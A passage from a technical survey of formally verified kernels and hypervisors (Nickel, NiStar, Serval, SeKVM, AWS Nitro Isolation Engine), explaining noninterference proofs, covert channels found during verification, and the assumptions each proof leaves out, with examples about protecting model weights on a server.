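Nobody has to trust the invariant or the relation, because any pair that passes the checks is enough to prove the theorem. An outsider can learn what the theorem guarantees by reading the policy alone. For mCertiKOS, by contrast, a reader has to judge whether the observation function captures what it should.

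### A covert channel from policy to redesign

A developer could use Nickel to find a leak through process numbers, like the one in the original mCertiKOS. Suppose the policy forbids any flow between programs A and B, and the interface's `spawn` call creates a process and returns the next unused number. B calls `spawn` and gets 3, A calls it and gets 4, and B calls it again and gets 5. If A's call is deleted, B's second call returns 4 instead of 5, so noninterference fails.

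The developer doesn't need to think of this sequence. They might begin with a relation under which two states look the same to B if B's processes are the same in both. Z3 can then pick one state in which the next number is 4 and another in which it is 5. The two states look the same to B, but `spawn` returns different numbers, so output consistency fails. Nickel reports the operation, its arguments, the two states and the condition that failed.

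A failed condition may mean only that the developer chose a poor relation, so they next try adding the lowest unused number to what B can observe. Local respect now fails, because A's call changes that number from 4 to 5 and the policy forbids A from influencing B. The proof fails whether or not the relation includes the number, so the developer has to change the interface.

One redesign reserves a separate range of numbers for each parent, as mCertiKOS does. The result of B's call then depends only on B's own number and how many children B has. A can't change that count, so a relation that includes it passes both conditions. Several earlier systems instead encrypt the numbers so that nobody can predict them. This leaks very little in practice, but it still violates noninterference as Nickel defines it.

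To test Nickel, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues took a working specification and added each kind of covert channel in their survey, including channels through error codes, memory exhaustion and scheduling. Nickel returned a counterexample every time.

The code behind a secure interface must preserve its security. Nickel requires the code to return the same output as the specification for every sequence of actions, and the specification can't leave any choice open. For example, it can't define a call as returning "some free page". The developer can instead make the caller choose the page, write the kernel's method of choosing into the specification, or hide physical page numbers from programs.

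### NiStar and deliberate release

The largest system that the team verified with Nickel is NiStar, a kernel modelled on an earlier research system called HiStar. Its users set the policy by attaching labels to programs and data. Each object has a secrecy label $S$, an integrity label $I$ and an ownership label $O$, all of which are sets of tags. Information may flow from object 1 to object 2 if

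$(S_1 - O_1) \subseteq (S_2 \cup O_2)$ and $(I_2 - O_2) \subseteq (I_1 \cup O_1)$.

A weight server could use a single secrecy tag, $w$. The inference program has $S = \{w\}$, the release component has $O = \{w\}$, and all other labels, including the network's, are empty. The inference program may send data to the release component, because $\{w\} \subseteq \{w\}$, but not to the network, because $\{w\}$ is not a subset of the empty set. The release component may send data to the network, because its secrecy label is empty.

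This policy is intransitive. A transitive policy that permitted the first two flows would also have to permit the third. *A note on verifying information flow control systems with Nickel* (Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) explains that the team first tried to make do with transitive noninterference.

Ironclad, an earlier verified system, separates out the step that releases data, proves noninterference for the code before and after it, and proves only that the release step follows its specification. This workaround didn't suit NiStar, because the team could not see how to separate the release part of each system call.

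The other workaround treated every operation as if it owned every tag. This made the policy transitive, and the checks still caught many covert channels. But they also accepted a bogus system call that let one user, Alice, release another user's data. Under the intransitive definition, Alice can release only her own data. NiStar's theorem does not address whether her release program sends out the right data.

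An intermediary can also hide leaks that the policy was meant to prevent. The policy for NiKOS, the team's small copy of mCertiKOS, lets information flow from every process to the scheduler and from the scheduler to every process. Two processes could therefore communicate through the scheduler without violating the policy. The team later built a version, NiKOS+, in which nothing may flow to the scheduler. A release component that served all of a company's customers would have a similar weakness, because one customer's data could appear in another customer's answer without violating the policy.

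### Channels in HiStar

Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues changed HiStar's design in several places so that NiStar would pass verification. HiStar groups memory and other resources into containers with quotas, but its top-level container has an infinite quota, so programs could signal to each other by using up the memory. NiStar sets that quota to the number of pages the machine has. Quotas can move between containers when the labels allow it, which wastes less memory than giving every program a fixed share.

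HiStar also lets a program delete an object it has no permission to write to, provided it can write to the object's container. Another program that can read the object learns one bit from whether it still exists. NiStar also requires permission to write to the object itself. The drawback is that a user can create objects that nobody else can delete, although these still count against a quota.

The scheduler goes through a fixed number of time slots in order. A program can write a thread's identifier into a slot if the program's labels allow it. The scheduler runs that thread only if the thread is allowed to read the slot, and otherwise the processor idles. This gives programs more control than seL4's fixed schedule.

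The team tested the scheduler by having one process repeatedly create and kill 30 children while another counted the slots between its own turns. Under an ordinary round-robin scheduler the gaps varied with the first process's activity, but under NiStar's they stayed constant. Both the test and the proof measure time in slots, so neither covers physical timing.

### Three verified systems

The third system was a model of ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems that specifies how isolated partitions exchange messages. Nickel reproduced three covert channels that other researchers had already found in the standard, caused by missing permission checks, identifiers drawn from a shared range and error codes that reveal too much. Once the team fixed the channels, verification succeeded, though it covered only the model because there was no implementation. The policy treats the component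 that carries messages as a single domain, so it can't catch leaks that arise when that component mixes data from different ports.

| | NiStar | NiKOS | ARINC 653 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 46 | 7 | 14 |
| Policy (lines) | 26 | 14 | 33 |
| Interface specification (lines) | 714 | 82 | 240 |
| Invariants and relations (lines) | 716 | 156 | 146 |
| Code for the interface (lines) | 3,155 | 343 | None |
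| Solver time on four cores | 72 minutes | 7 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Specification and proof, by one person | 6 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week |

NiStar needed less than a quarter of a line of proof input for each line of code, compared with about three lines of proof per line of C for seL4's confidentiality proof alone. The comparison favors NiStar because the team designed the kernel to suit the solver. Several researchers built NiStar in about six months. The table excludes the 4,829 lines of library and startup code that NiStar and NiKOS share, and the startup code is unverified.

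Most of the proof effort went into finding the right relation, because it was hard to determine what each domain can observe. This became harder as the state and the number of operations grew, so a solver doesn't remove all the difficult work.

### Serval

Nickel, like Hyperkernel, verifies code only down to LLVM IR. *Scaling symbolic evaluation for automated verification of systems code with Serval* (Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to the finished machine code. A Serval user writes an interpreter for a processor's instructions, an ordinary program that executes them one at a time. The interpreter is written in Rosette, a language that can also run it on symbolic values instead of specific ones.

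One of the paper's examples is a short program that replaces the number in a register with its sign. If the register holds 42, the interpreter returns 1. If it holds a symbol $X$, the interpreter returns the expression "−1 if $X < 0$, 1 if $X > 0$, otherwise 0", which covers every possible input. Z3 or a similar solver can then check that expression against the specification.

Branches make this slow because Rosette may merge the two outcomes of a branch, turning the address of the next instruction into an expression such as "4 if $X < 0$, otherwise 2". The interpreter would then try every instruction in the program at every step. Serval splits such an expression into its possible addresses and follows each one separately. Without this and similar optimisations, none of the correctness proofs for the two systems below finished.

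Serval's interpreter for RISC-V processors has 1,036 lines and works on the complete binary. The proof therefore doesn't rely on the compiler, assembler or linker, and it covers the code that starts the machine and switches registers. For small systems, this covers the assembly code that seL4's proof omits and the steps from assembly to binary that mCertiKOS's proof omits. The proof does rely on the interpreter, Rosette, the solver and the processor. The team found two bugs in the RISC-V processor it used and had to work around them.

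### CertiKOS and Komodo again

The team moved both systems to RISC-V and verified them again. Although nobody had designed their interfaces for a solver, neither contained unbounded loops.

The work exposed two problems in CertiKOS. Its specification treated loading a program into a new process as having no effect, but the code used some of the process's memory quota. The original proof did not reveal this mismatch because it assumed the loading code was correct. The team had already found the mismatch while building NiKOS. In the RISC-V version, each new process loads its own program, so a bug in the loader affects only that process.

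The other problem was in the repaired numbering scheme. If process 1 is allowed three children, they get the numbers 4, 5 and 6 in order. The number 5 therefore reveals to a child that its parent already had one child, even if the parent's program wasn't meant to reveal this. The original theorem allows the leak because it doesn't restrict what a parent passes to a child at creation. In the new version, the parent chooses any unused number from its range.

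Nelson and colleagues could not prove the original CertiKOS theorem in Serval, because the theorem treats everything between a process giving up the processor and getting it back as one step, which can contain any number of actions by other processes. They instead proved two substitutes that cover one action at a time. The first is the set of three conditions from which the original proof derives the theorem. The second is Nickel's set of conditions, which exposed the leak to the child process.

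The Komodo port is based on the early, unverified C prototype instead of the verified assembly, because the prototype was easier to understand and reuse. The port has no attestation and can't change an enclave's memory while the enclave runs. The proofs show that the binary follows its specification and satisfies noninterference, using the definition that closes the gap in Komodo's integrity theorem. The proofs for both ports don't cover DMA attacks, because RISC-V had no IOMMU at the time.

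In a 2020 survey, Nelson and colleagues found that verified systems define noninterference in different ways, often with small variations that make it harder to tell what each result means for security.

The team also used Serval to look for bugs in other people's code. They checked Keystone, an enclave monitor for RISC-V, and two compilers in the Linux kernel that translate small programs called BPF programs into machine code for RISC-V and 32-bit x86. They found 18 new bugs in total, and the developers confirmed and fixed all of them. The group, UNSAT, also lists a 2020 paper on the Linux compilers among its publications.

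### Solvers and proof assistants

Saving labour is a strong argument for using solvers. One person verified NiStar's interface and code in six weeks, and a failed check produces a concrete counterexample that helps with debugging. Rechecking a system after a change mostly means running the solver again, which suits software that needs regular updates.

This approach sacrifices generality, as Nelson acknowledges in *Retrofitting automated verification to systems code by scaling symbolic evaluation*. Developers have to build specialised tools and design their systems around them. On a seL4 mailing list, Gernot Heiser (2018), who had guided the Hyperkernel paper through its final revisions, called full automation an impressive achievement. But he described Hyperkernel as a "toy system" and argued that the ban on unbounded loops prevents the approach from scaling to real systems, even one as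 simple as seL4. Nelson and colleagues agree that their method can't handle seL4's interface, because taking back a capability may require a loop over a structure of any size. The method also can't handle common Unix calls such as `fork` and `exec`.

Later work answers part of Heiser's objection. NiStar's prototype can run a web server and an emulator that boots Linux, and the CertiKOS and Komodo ports show that the method also works on interfaces designed for other tools. But these are all small kernels or monitors, and they provide no evidence that a solver could verify Linux or a GPU driver. For a weight server, the method would better suit a small monitor underneath Linux, or a release component that handles messages of limited size.

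Using a proof assistant also means trusting less code. Isabelle's small core checks every step, whereas a mistake anywhere in Z3's much larger code could make it accept a false claim. Hyperkernel reran its proofs with a version of Z3 from each month since January 2016, and none found a counterexample. This is only weak evidence that Z3 was right, because successive versions share most of their code. Nickel limits its reliance on Z3 by using Coq to prove that the unwinding conditions imply noninterference, so Z3 only has to check the conditions for each system.

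Proof assistants can also express claims about runs of any length, which Serval can't. Richer logic would help with concurrency too, but neither Nickel nor Serval supports concurrency. All the kernels and monitors the group verified run on one core, with interrupts off while that code is working. NiStar's device drivers have to poll their devices, as seL4's do under its confidentiality theorem. None of the proofs covers caches or other hardware side channels.

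## The SeKVM hypervisor

seL4, mCertiKOS, Komodo and NiStar are small systems, each designed or adapted for verification by the team that verified it. Cloud companies run their customers' virtual machines on much larger hypervisors. One of the most widely used is KVM, which is part of Linux, and together they have more than 2 million lines of code, over 200 times as many as seL4. Under Heiser's rule, proof effort rises with the square of the specification's size. If the specification grew in proportion to the code, a direct proof of KVM and Linux would take tens of thousands of times as much work as the seL4 proof. An earlier project verified about 20% of the code of Microsoft's Hyper-V but proved no security property of the whole hypervisor.

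In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) at Columbia University avoided having to verify most of KVM. They moved everything that protects virtual machines' data into a small core called KCore and treated the rest, called KServ, as an attacker. They proved in Coq that KCore keeps each virtual machine's data from KServ and from the other virtual machines, whatever KServ does. They call this approach microverification and the resulting hypervisor SeKVM.

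### Splitting KVM in two

KCore runs at the privilege level that Arm processors reserve for hypervisors. KServ, which includes the whole host Linux kernel, runs one level below, where guest operating systems also run. KServ still schedules the virtual machines, finds memory for them and emulates their devices. But whenever a virtual machine stops running, KCore takes control and saves the machine's registers in its private memory before it lets KServ run.

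KCore also controls the stage-two tables, which determine what physical memory each virtual machine can reach. KServ has such a table too, so KCore can take pages away from it. KCore records whether each physical page belongs to KCore itself, KServ or a particular virtual machine.

Suppose virtual machine 3 uses an address that is not yet mapped to physical memory. KCore passes the request to KServ, which owns the free pages and proposes page 500. KCore checks that KServ owns page 500 and that no device belonging to KServ or another virtual machine can reach it. It then removes the page from KServ's table, records machine 3 as the owner and adds the page to machine 3's table. When machine 3 shuts down permanently, KCore fills the page with zeros before returning it to KServ.

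KServ has no access to the virtual machines' secrets, so its choice of page can't reveal one the way the earlier allocator's choice of "some free page" did.

| Component | Lines |
|---|---|
| KCore, C code | 3,400 |
| KCore, assembly code | 400 |
| Cryptographic library inside KCore | 10,100 |
| Changes to the rest of KVM | 1,500 |
| Changes to QEMU, the program that emulates devices | 70 |
| Specifications and proofs in Coq | 32,700 |

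Splitting KVM took one person-year and the Coq work took two. The first version used Linux 4.18. For *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) moved SeKVM to Linux 5.4 by changing fewer than 100 lines of KServ, without changing KCore or its proofs. This matters for a server that needs regular Linux updates, because most of them affect only code that the proof already treats as hostile.

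SeKVM also runs at a practical speed. Basic operations such as a call from a virtual machine to the hypervisor took 17% to 28% more processor cycles than on ordinary KVM. Most real applications ran less than 10% slower than on the same hardware without a hypervisor. Sending data in bulk slowed down the most, because the virtual machine has to call KCore for each packet. The test machine had eight processor cores and 16 GB of memory, and none of the benchmarks used a GPU.

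### Layers and several processors

The team verified KCore's 34 layers one at a time, starting from a model of the Arm hardware and using a method from CertiKOS. If module $M_1$ running on layer $L_0$ refines $L_1$, and $M_2$ running on $L_1$ refines $L_2$, then the two modules together, running on $L_0$, refine $L_2$. The top layer describes KCore's whole interface to KServ and the virtual machines, which consists of 20 calls and 5 fault handlers.

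Unlike the earlier kernels and monitors, SeKVM runs on several processors at once, so a program on one processor may observe the effects of an unfinished call on another.

Suppose KCore needs to give virtual machine A access to page 500. Badly written code might first write 501 into A's table and then correct it to 500. Page 501 belongs to virtual machine B. KCore holds a lock during the update, so no other part of KCore can read the wrong entry. But the hardware that translates addresses doesn't check locks, so if A is also running on a second processor, it can read B's page before the correction.

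This code would pass an ordinary refinement proof, because the table ends up correct. Li and colleagues say that earlier techniques, including the one for CertiKOS, would miss the leak. Their remedy, transparent trace refinement, requires the proof to list what another processor could observe during the update. The specification's list is "old entry, 500", but the careless code's list is "old entry, 501, 500". The proof fails because the specification doesn't allow another processor to observe 501.

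If the code is correct, any read by another processor gives the same result as a read before or after the whole update, so proofs about the higher layers can treat the update as a single step. Otherwise, every one of those proofs would have to account for what other processors might do between each pair of instructions.

The proof also has to cover every way the processors' actions can interleave. The model logs every action on shared data and computes the current state by replaying the log. Before a processor accesses shared data, the model adds an arbitrary series of actions by the other processors to the log. These actions need only follow the rules that the team has proved every processor's KCore code obeys.

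### Outdated translations and caches

The team's second paper adds the TLB to the hardware model. When KCore takes a page from KServ, it must remove the page from KServ's table before clearing the old translation from the TLB. If KCore cleared the TLB first, KServ could reload the old translation by using the page from another processor before KCore changed the table. The proof detects this mistake by comparing who can reach each page through the tables with who can reach it through the TLB.

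Arm's caches create another risk. KCore writes zeros over a page before reusing it, but the zeros may at first exist only in the cache, while main memory still holds the old data. A malicious virtual machine that receives the page could turn off caching in its own address tables and read the old data directly from main memory. KCore therefore has to force the zeros out to main memory, and Li and colleagues proved that it does.

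These details also affect speed. If the proof left out the TLB's labels, which show whose translation each entry is, the hypervisor would have to empty the TLB at every switch between a virtual machine and KServ. When the team tried this, some applications had up to 70% more overhead.

### Noninterference at the top layer

For each domain $p$, which is either KServ or a virtual machine, a function $V(\sigma, p)$ returns the part of state $\sigma$ that is private to $p$. This part includes $p$'s memory, its saved registers and, while $p$ is running, the processor's registers. $V$ serves the same purpose as the observation function for mCertiKOS.

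The proof also extends the argument for mCertiKOS. The team again proved, for every operation in the top layer, that $p$ learns nothing from its own steps, from other domains' steps or from getting the processor back. With several processors, the proof needs a fourth condition, that actions on the other processors keep indistinguishable states indistinguishable. This follows from the first three conditions because the other processors run the same operations. As in Komodo's proof, the observer is the attacker (here KServ or another virtual machine) when proving confidentiality and the protected party when proving integrity.

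### Encrypted data and other intended releases

A virtual machine has to send data through KServ, which runs the network driver. Suppose the virtual machine holds the secret 7 in one run and 9 in another. It encrypts the secret, which gives 52 in the first run and 81 in the second, and puts the result in a page it shares with KServ. KServ can't decrypt either number, but it reads a different number in each run, so strict noninterference fails.

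The proof avoids this problem with a data oracle. Whenever KServ reads from the shared page, the proof replaces the real value with the next number in a sequence that depends only on KServ's own state. That state is the same in both runs, so KServ reads the same number in both, say 30. The sequence may contain any numbers, so the proof also covers what KServ would do after reading 52 or 81. If the two runs still differ for KServ, some other information must have leaked.

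The team used data oracles for three kinds of data from virtual machines: pages they explicitly share, register values that KServ needs to emulate a device, and requests to change their power state. The team also used oracles for what KServ passes to a virtual machine, including KServ's selection of pages, the contents of those pages and KServ's scheduling decisions.

This has much the same effect as Komodo's axioms, which treat a released value as equal in both runs. It would expose a bug that made KCore release private data the virtual machine hadn't shared. But KCore doesn't check whether a virtual machine has encrypted the pages it shares, and the proof doesn't establish that the encryption is strong. Li and colleagues assume that virtual machines don't reveal their own data, on purpose or by accident, and they exclude attacks that take over the protected virtual machine.

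On a weight server, this assumption excludes a thief who has planted code in the inference program's virtual machine. If that code can control the guest kernel, it can call `grant`, which shares a whole region of memory with KServ. A few calls could expose all the weights in that memory without violating the theorem. SeKVM protects weights from the host's software, but it can't force answers to pass through a release component. Even if that component ran in a separate virtual machine, the inference machine could still share its pages directly with KServ, which controls the network.

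### Devices and the SMMU

Li and colleagues assume that an attacker may control the devices and attack memory through DMA. KCore confines each device with the SMMU, which translates the device's addresses using tables much like those for virtual machines. KServ contains the SMMU's driver, but KCore removes the SMMU's control registers from the memory that KServ can reach, so any attempt by KServ to use them transfers control to KCore, which checks the request.

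KServ can call KCore to create tables for a device and to add or remove pages. KCore adds a page only if the page's owner also owns the device. Once a virtual machine has booted, KServ can't change the tables of that machine's devices until the machine is powered off.

The team proved several facts about these tables:

- The code for the tables, which have several levels, behaves like a simple list that gives one physical page for each device address.
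- KCore clears the SMMU's own TLB after it removes a page.
- Every page in a device's table belongs to the device's owner.
- Reads and writes by one domain's devices don't change another domain's private state.

Unlike seL4's proof, this one therefore doesn't need devices or their drivers to behave correctly. It assumes that the SMMU works as the model describes and that all device memory accesses go through the SMMU. The function $V$ doesn't include memory inside a device, so the theorem doesn't protect weights once they are in a GPU's own memory.

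### Flaws in the earlier code

SeKVM grew out of HypSec, an unverified hypervisor with the same design, which members of the team had published in 2019. The noninterference proofs exposed five flaws in earlier versions of the code that a refinement proof alone could have missed.

One flaw was a race between two processors. While KCore was giving a page to a virtual machine on one processor, it could be handling a request from KServ for the same page on another. If the second processor checked the page's owner just before the first changed the owner, both KServ and the virtual machine got access. The team fixed this by making KCore hold a lock until the transfer was complete.

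Another flaw involved huge pages, which are 2 MB blocks of 512 ordinary pages. KCore checked the owner of only the first ordinary page, so KServ could keep access to some of the others. A third flaw was that KCore could replace a page that a virtual machine was already using, which would have let KServ tamper with the machine's data.

The other two flaws concerned the SMMU. KServ's devices could keep access to pages that KCore had given to a virtual machine, and KServ could change a virtual machine's device tables after it had booted. Work on the second paper also revealed that HypSec didn't clear the SMMU's TLB after removing a page. Although researchers had designed HypSec specifically to protect virtual machines from their host, its DMA control code still had several errors.

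### Arm's relaxed memory ordering

The proofs in both 2021 papers assume sequentially consistent hardware, where memory accesses happen one at a time and each processor's accesses follow the order in its program. Real Arm processors can reorder accesses to save time. Li and colleagues argued briefly that this makes no difference, because KCore protects shared data with locks whose barrier instructions restrict reordering.

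On Arm, protecting all shared data with locks doesn't by itself guarantee that a program behaves as it would on the simplified processor. Tao, Yao and colleagues showed in *Formal Verification of a Multiprocessor Hypervisor on Arm Relaxed Memory Hardware* that establishing this requires a much more careful proof.

One of their examples is a function that gives each new virtual machine the next unused number. Suppose the next number is 8 and two processors call the function at once. Processor 1 gets the lock and reads 8. Processor 2 should wait for the lock, but it speculatively reads the number early and also gets 8. Processor 1 then stores 9 and releases the lock. Processor 2 now finds the lock free, which confirms the speculation, so it keeps the 8. Two virtual machines now have the same number, although the function is provably correct on a sequentially consistent processor. KCore uses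 these numbers to record each page's owner, so it could treat one machine's memory as the other's.

A barrier in the lock code prevents this. A processor may also mark a virtual machine as ready to run elsewhere before it finishes saving the registers, so another processor restores old values. Or it may clear the TLB before it removes a page from the page table, even though the program gives the instructions in the correct order, which brings back the TLB leak described earlier.

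Proving all of KCore directly on a realistic model of Arm would have been impractical. Tao and colleagues instead identified six conditions under which a proof on the simplified model carries over:

- The kernel synchronises all access to shared data, except inside the code for locks and address tables.
- Barriers prevent accesses from moving out of the sections that locks protect.
- The kernel only ever fills empty entries in its own address table and never changes existing ones.
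- If it makes several changes to a shared table while holding a lock, then whatever order they take effect in, another processor sees the old result, the final result or a page fault.
- After removing or changing an entry, the kernel executes a barrier and then clears the TLB.
- User programs can't modify the kernel's memory, and the kernel either doesn't read theirs or has a proof that doesn't depend on what they do.

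They proved that if a kernel meets these conditions, anything it can do on an Armv8 processor it can also do on the simplified one. The central step of the proof is to find an order for the lock-protected sections of code. When two processors use the same data, the barriers force one section to finish before the other starts. Accesses to unrelated data can happen in any order without affecting the result, so some sequential order always explains what the real processor did.

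SeKVM met the conditions without changes to its code or its earlier proofs. The theorem covers only KCore's behaviour, so virtual machines may still run programs that depend on the order of memory accesses.

The treatment of address tables may still need more work. Simner, Armstrong and colleagues studied how Arm processors behave when software changes address tables that are in use. They say that earlier verification of operating systems and hypervisors "has had to make major simplifying assumptions" in this area. They built a more detailed model in discussion with Arm and tested it on cases from pKVM, a hypervisor that Google is developing.

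Outsiders can check the SeKVM proofs because the code and the Coq files are public. Independent reviewers reproduced the results of the relaxed-memory paper, according to sysartifacts' *Artifact Review Summary*. SeKVM is a research prototype, though the work on Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine, a commercial hypervisor component, cites it.

### Remaining assumptions

The compiler is still part of the trusted computing base. The team verified the C code and the assembly code separately and couldn't join the proofs, because no verified compiler exists for multiprocessor Arm code. The cryptographic library has its own proofs in F\*, which the team didn't connect to the Coq proofs either. A mistake in the hand translation of the assembly code into Coq could also mean that the proof covers slightly different code from what runs.

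The proof assumes that the hardware has no bugs, that the host machine is uncompromised when it first starts, and that cryptographic keys are stored securely. KCore uses such keys to check each virtual machine's boot image and to encrypt the virtual machine's data before KServ saves or moves it.

SeKVM's threat model excludes side channels, but an attacker who controls KServ has as much opportunity to use them as one who controls the operating system under Komodo.

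## The AWS Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, now uses a split much like SeKVM's on machines it rents to customers. In December 2025 it announced the Nitro Isolation Engine together with Graviton5, an Arm server processor with 192 cores. The first Graviton5 machines became generally available in June 2026 (InfoQ, 2026), and the engine is always on.

Virtual machines that AWS rents to different customers can share one physical machine. Since 2017, a program called the Nitro Hypervisor has kept them apart, and customers have had to trust that it works correctly. The security firm Trail of Bits wrote in *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) that "we must assume it behaves correctly and not maliciously".

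### Dividing the hypervisor

The Nitro Hypervisor contains device drivers, business logic and AWS-specific features, and was not designed for verification. AWS therefore moved the code that enforces isolation into the engine, a small program that runs beneath the hypervisor. The engine is written in Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors that C allows. Mulligan (2025) announced the result to other researchers in *Nitro Isolation Engine* and named control of the stage-two tables as the engine's main means of isolation.

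The hypervisor still creates, schedules and migrates virtual machines and allocates resources to them. But it is no longer privileged, and must call the engine for any operation that touches a virtual machine's state. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* traces this design to Rushby, who in 1981 proposed a "separation kernel" that enforces isolation and leaves all other decisions to other software.

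Suppose an attacker has taken over the Nitro Hypervisor and wants to read the memory of virtual machine A, which holds model weights. The attacker also rents virtual machine B. They could ask the engine to add one of A's pages to B's stage-two table, but the engine checks every request and should refuse this one. They could instead shut A down and give its pages to B. That should fail too, because the engine erases a virtual machine's memory before anyone can reuse it.

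The attacker could still refuse to run A or shut it down permanently. They would see whatever information the engine must release for the hypervisor to do its job. They could also choose when A runs and what runs next to it, which would help with timing attacks. Migration is another possible weak point, because it moves a virtual machine's memory to a different physical machine. Amazon Science lists migration among the hypervisor's tasks but doesn't explain how the engine protects the memory during the move.

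### Contracts for each function

AWS proves functional correctness, memory safety and termination together. The team writes a contract for each function, with a precondition and a postcondition, and proves that if the precondition is true when the function starts, the function always finishes and the postcondition is true when it does. In AWS's model, a function that crashes or follows an invalid pointer doesn't finish properly, so the proof also rules out those errors.

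One of Amazon Science's examples is `PSCI_CPU_ON`, a call that a virtual machine uses to turn on one of its virtual processors. A virtual processor must already be on to make the call, so if it tries to turn itself on, the contract requires the engine to return the error `AlreadyOn` and leave everything else unchanged.

To prove a contract, the team works out each operation's weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition under which the operation can't go wrong. For example, if `x` and `y` are 8-bit numbers, the weakest precondition for computing `x + y` is

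$x + y \leq 255$,

because a larger sum would overflow. If the contract promises that both numbers are at most 100, their sum is at most 200, and the proof of this step is complete.

The contracts use separation logic, which was designed for programs that manipulate memory through pointers. A contract in this logic describes only the memory that a function uses, and the logic guarantees that the rest stays the same. Without that guarantee, every contract would have to list all the tables and pages that the function doesn't change.

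### Rust inside Isabelle

The team wrote these proofs in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant used to verify seL4. They first defined μRust ("micro Rust"), a subset of Rust that is large enough for the engine but leaves out features that are hard to reason about, such as dynamic dispatch (choosing which function to call while the program is running). Isabelle lets users extend its syntax, so the team could write μRust code directly in Isabelle files and define each construct's meaning in higher-order logic.

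AWS has published the tools for this as a library called AutoCorrode. The library defines μRust and its separation logic, computes weakest preconditions and includes a set of automatic proof methods called Crush. It offers two models of memory. One stores whole values, which makes proofs simpler, and the other stores individual bytes, as real memory does. According to AWS Labs' *AutoCorrode*, anyone can download the library and have Isabelle recheck all its proofs with a single command. The library now includes an assistant that uses a language model to search for proofs, and Isabelle can check these proofs before the user sees them.

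Mulligan put the engine's models and proofs at about 260,000 lines in December 2025. By 2026, Chong, Dockins and colleagues put them at about 330,000 in a conference talk abstract. Neither source explains the difference. *Isabelle/HOL*, an Amazon article reposted by the University of Washington, says that specifications, including a description of the Graviton5 architecture, make up much of the total. The line count therefore covers the whole formal model, and AWS gives no separate figure for confidentiality.

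### What an observer may learn

The confidentiality proof uses a more abstract specification, in which each call to the engine is a single step. Amazon Science describes the same condition as in the earlier proofs. If an observer can't tell two states apart before a step, that observer must not be able to tell them apart after it.

The theorem is weaker than that, because it holds only "up to permitted flows" of declassified information out of a virtual machine. Some exceptions are unavoidable. For example, SeKVM's proof had to allow the host to see the register values it needed for emulating devices, and the Nitro Hypervisor probably needs similar information. But the strength of the guarantee depends on which flows are permitted. If they included all of a virtual machine's registers at every interruption, the theorem would hold even for a system that constantly leaked encryption keys.

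The definition of the observer matters just as much. If the observer couldn't see a register that the hypervisor can read, the theorem would not cover any secret left there. Chong and colleagues describe their observer as "expansive" and as monitoring the system's actions, but their abstract doesn't list what it sees or which releases are permitted. To support AWS's claims about a compromised hypervisor, the observer would have to see at least what that hypervisor sees, including the results of its calls to the engine, the memory it can reach and the contents of the registers after a virtual machine stops.

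A refinement proof connects the abstract specification to the contracts for the Rust code, but Amazon Science doesn't explain how AWS avoided the refinement paradox.

A separate integrity theorem states that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of every other virtual machine unchanged. It concerns a single run, whereas Komodo's integrity theorem compares two and so would have allowed a call that overwrites an enclave's memory with zeros in both. AWS's theorem would exclude such a call if it were part of an operation on another virtual machine. Each operation's contract determines what it may do to its own target.

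### Locks and 192 cores

Many cores can call the engine at once, so it needs locks to stop them from changing the same data simultaneously. AWS verified these outside Isabelle, using two other tools. Iris is a framework for proofs about concurrent programs in Coq, and Verus checks Rust code with an SMT solver. Mulligan lists proofs of three mechanisms:

- ticket locks, where each core takes a number and waits for its turn
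- mutexes, which let only one core at a time use some data
- rendezvous barriers, which hold each core until all of them have arrived

Parno (2026), in *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*, confirms that AWS uses Verus on key components of the engine.

The hardware that reads the stage-two tables ignores locks, so AWS can't treat each call as a single step just because the locks are correct. It also needs an argument like the SeKVM team's. Amazon Science says it will explain its reasoning about concurrent code in future posts. Mulligan doesn't say whether the lock proofs account for Arm's reordering of memory accesses.

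### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers only part of the engine, which is itself only part of the hypervisor, although AWS calls the result the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. The main sources for the proof's limits are an abstract by Chong and colleagues and *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, a post by Saidi, an AWS vice president. AWS relies on separate work for boot firmware and timing.

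| Part of the system | Status |
|---|---|
| Calls that create, run and remove virtual machines | Proved |
| Power management for virtual machines | Proved |
| Handling of failed memory accesses (aborts) | Partly proved |
| Management of PCI devices | Not yet proved |
| Virtual interrupt controller | Not yet proved |
| Rust compiler | Assumed correct |
| Processor and other hardware | Assumed correct |
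| Boot firmware | Some properties proved separately |
| Timing | Absent from AWS's list of claims |

The gaps inside the engine are more serious than they may appear in the table. Saidi claims isolation "for any sequence of events covered by the verification", but an attacker who controls the Nitro Hypervisor can make a call that the proof doesn't cover. The code for that call has the same privileges as the rest of the engine, so a bug in it could alter the stage-two tables and invalidate what AWS proved about the other calls. Rust's checks and AWS's testing still make such a bug less likely.

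PCI is the standard connection for GPUs, network cards and storage. Saidi says the engine mediates all access to I/O devices, but for PCI devices that claim depends on testing and review until AWS finishes the proof. The seL4 team found that interrupts can also carry information.

seL4's proofs also relied on a correct compiler until that project began to compare the compiled program with the proof. Saidi doesn't mention assembly code, which a hypervisor normally needs for saving and restoring registers.

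AWS tests some of what it can't prove. The team used Isabelle to turn parts of the specification into executable programs, then used those programs to check that the real system conforms to the specification. They also use Kani, a tool that checks Rust code exhaustively up to a fixed limit, such as a maximum number of loop iterations. The session description for Wilson's (2026) conference talk, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, mentions earlier proofs about the boot firmware and the component that receives administrative commands.

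AWS relies on the design of its machines to protect against timing leaks. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, different customers don't share a core's threads or its two inner caches. This removes some of the channels most useful to an attacker, but it doesn't cover the large outer cache, which the cores of a server processor usually share. AWS has used formal methods against timing leaks in s2n-tls, its software for encrypted connections, but that is a single program with a narrow task.

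### Trusting a vendor's proof

Almost everything that outsiders know about the proof comes from AWS. InfoQ (2026) reported in January that AWS would give customers access to the engine's code and proofs. In June, Saidi still described access as a plan, and said it would let "third parties" inspect and review the code and proofs.

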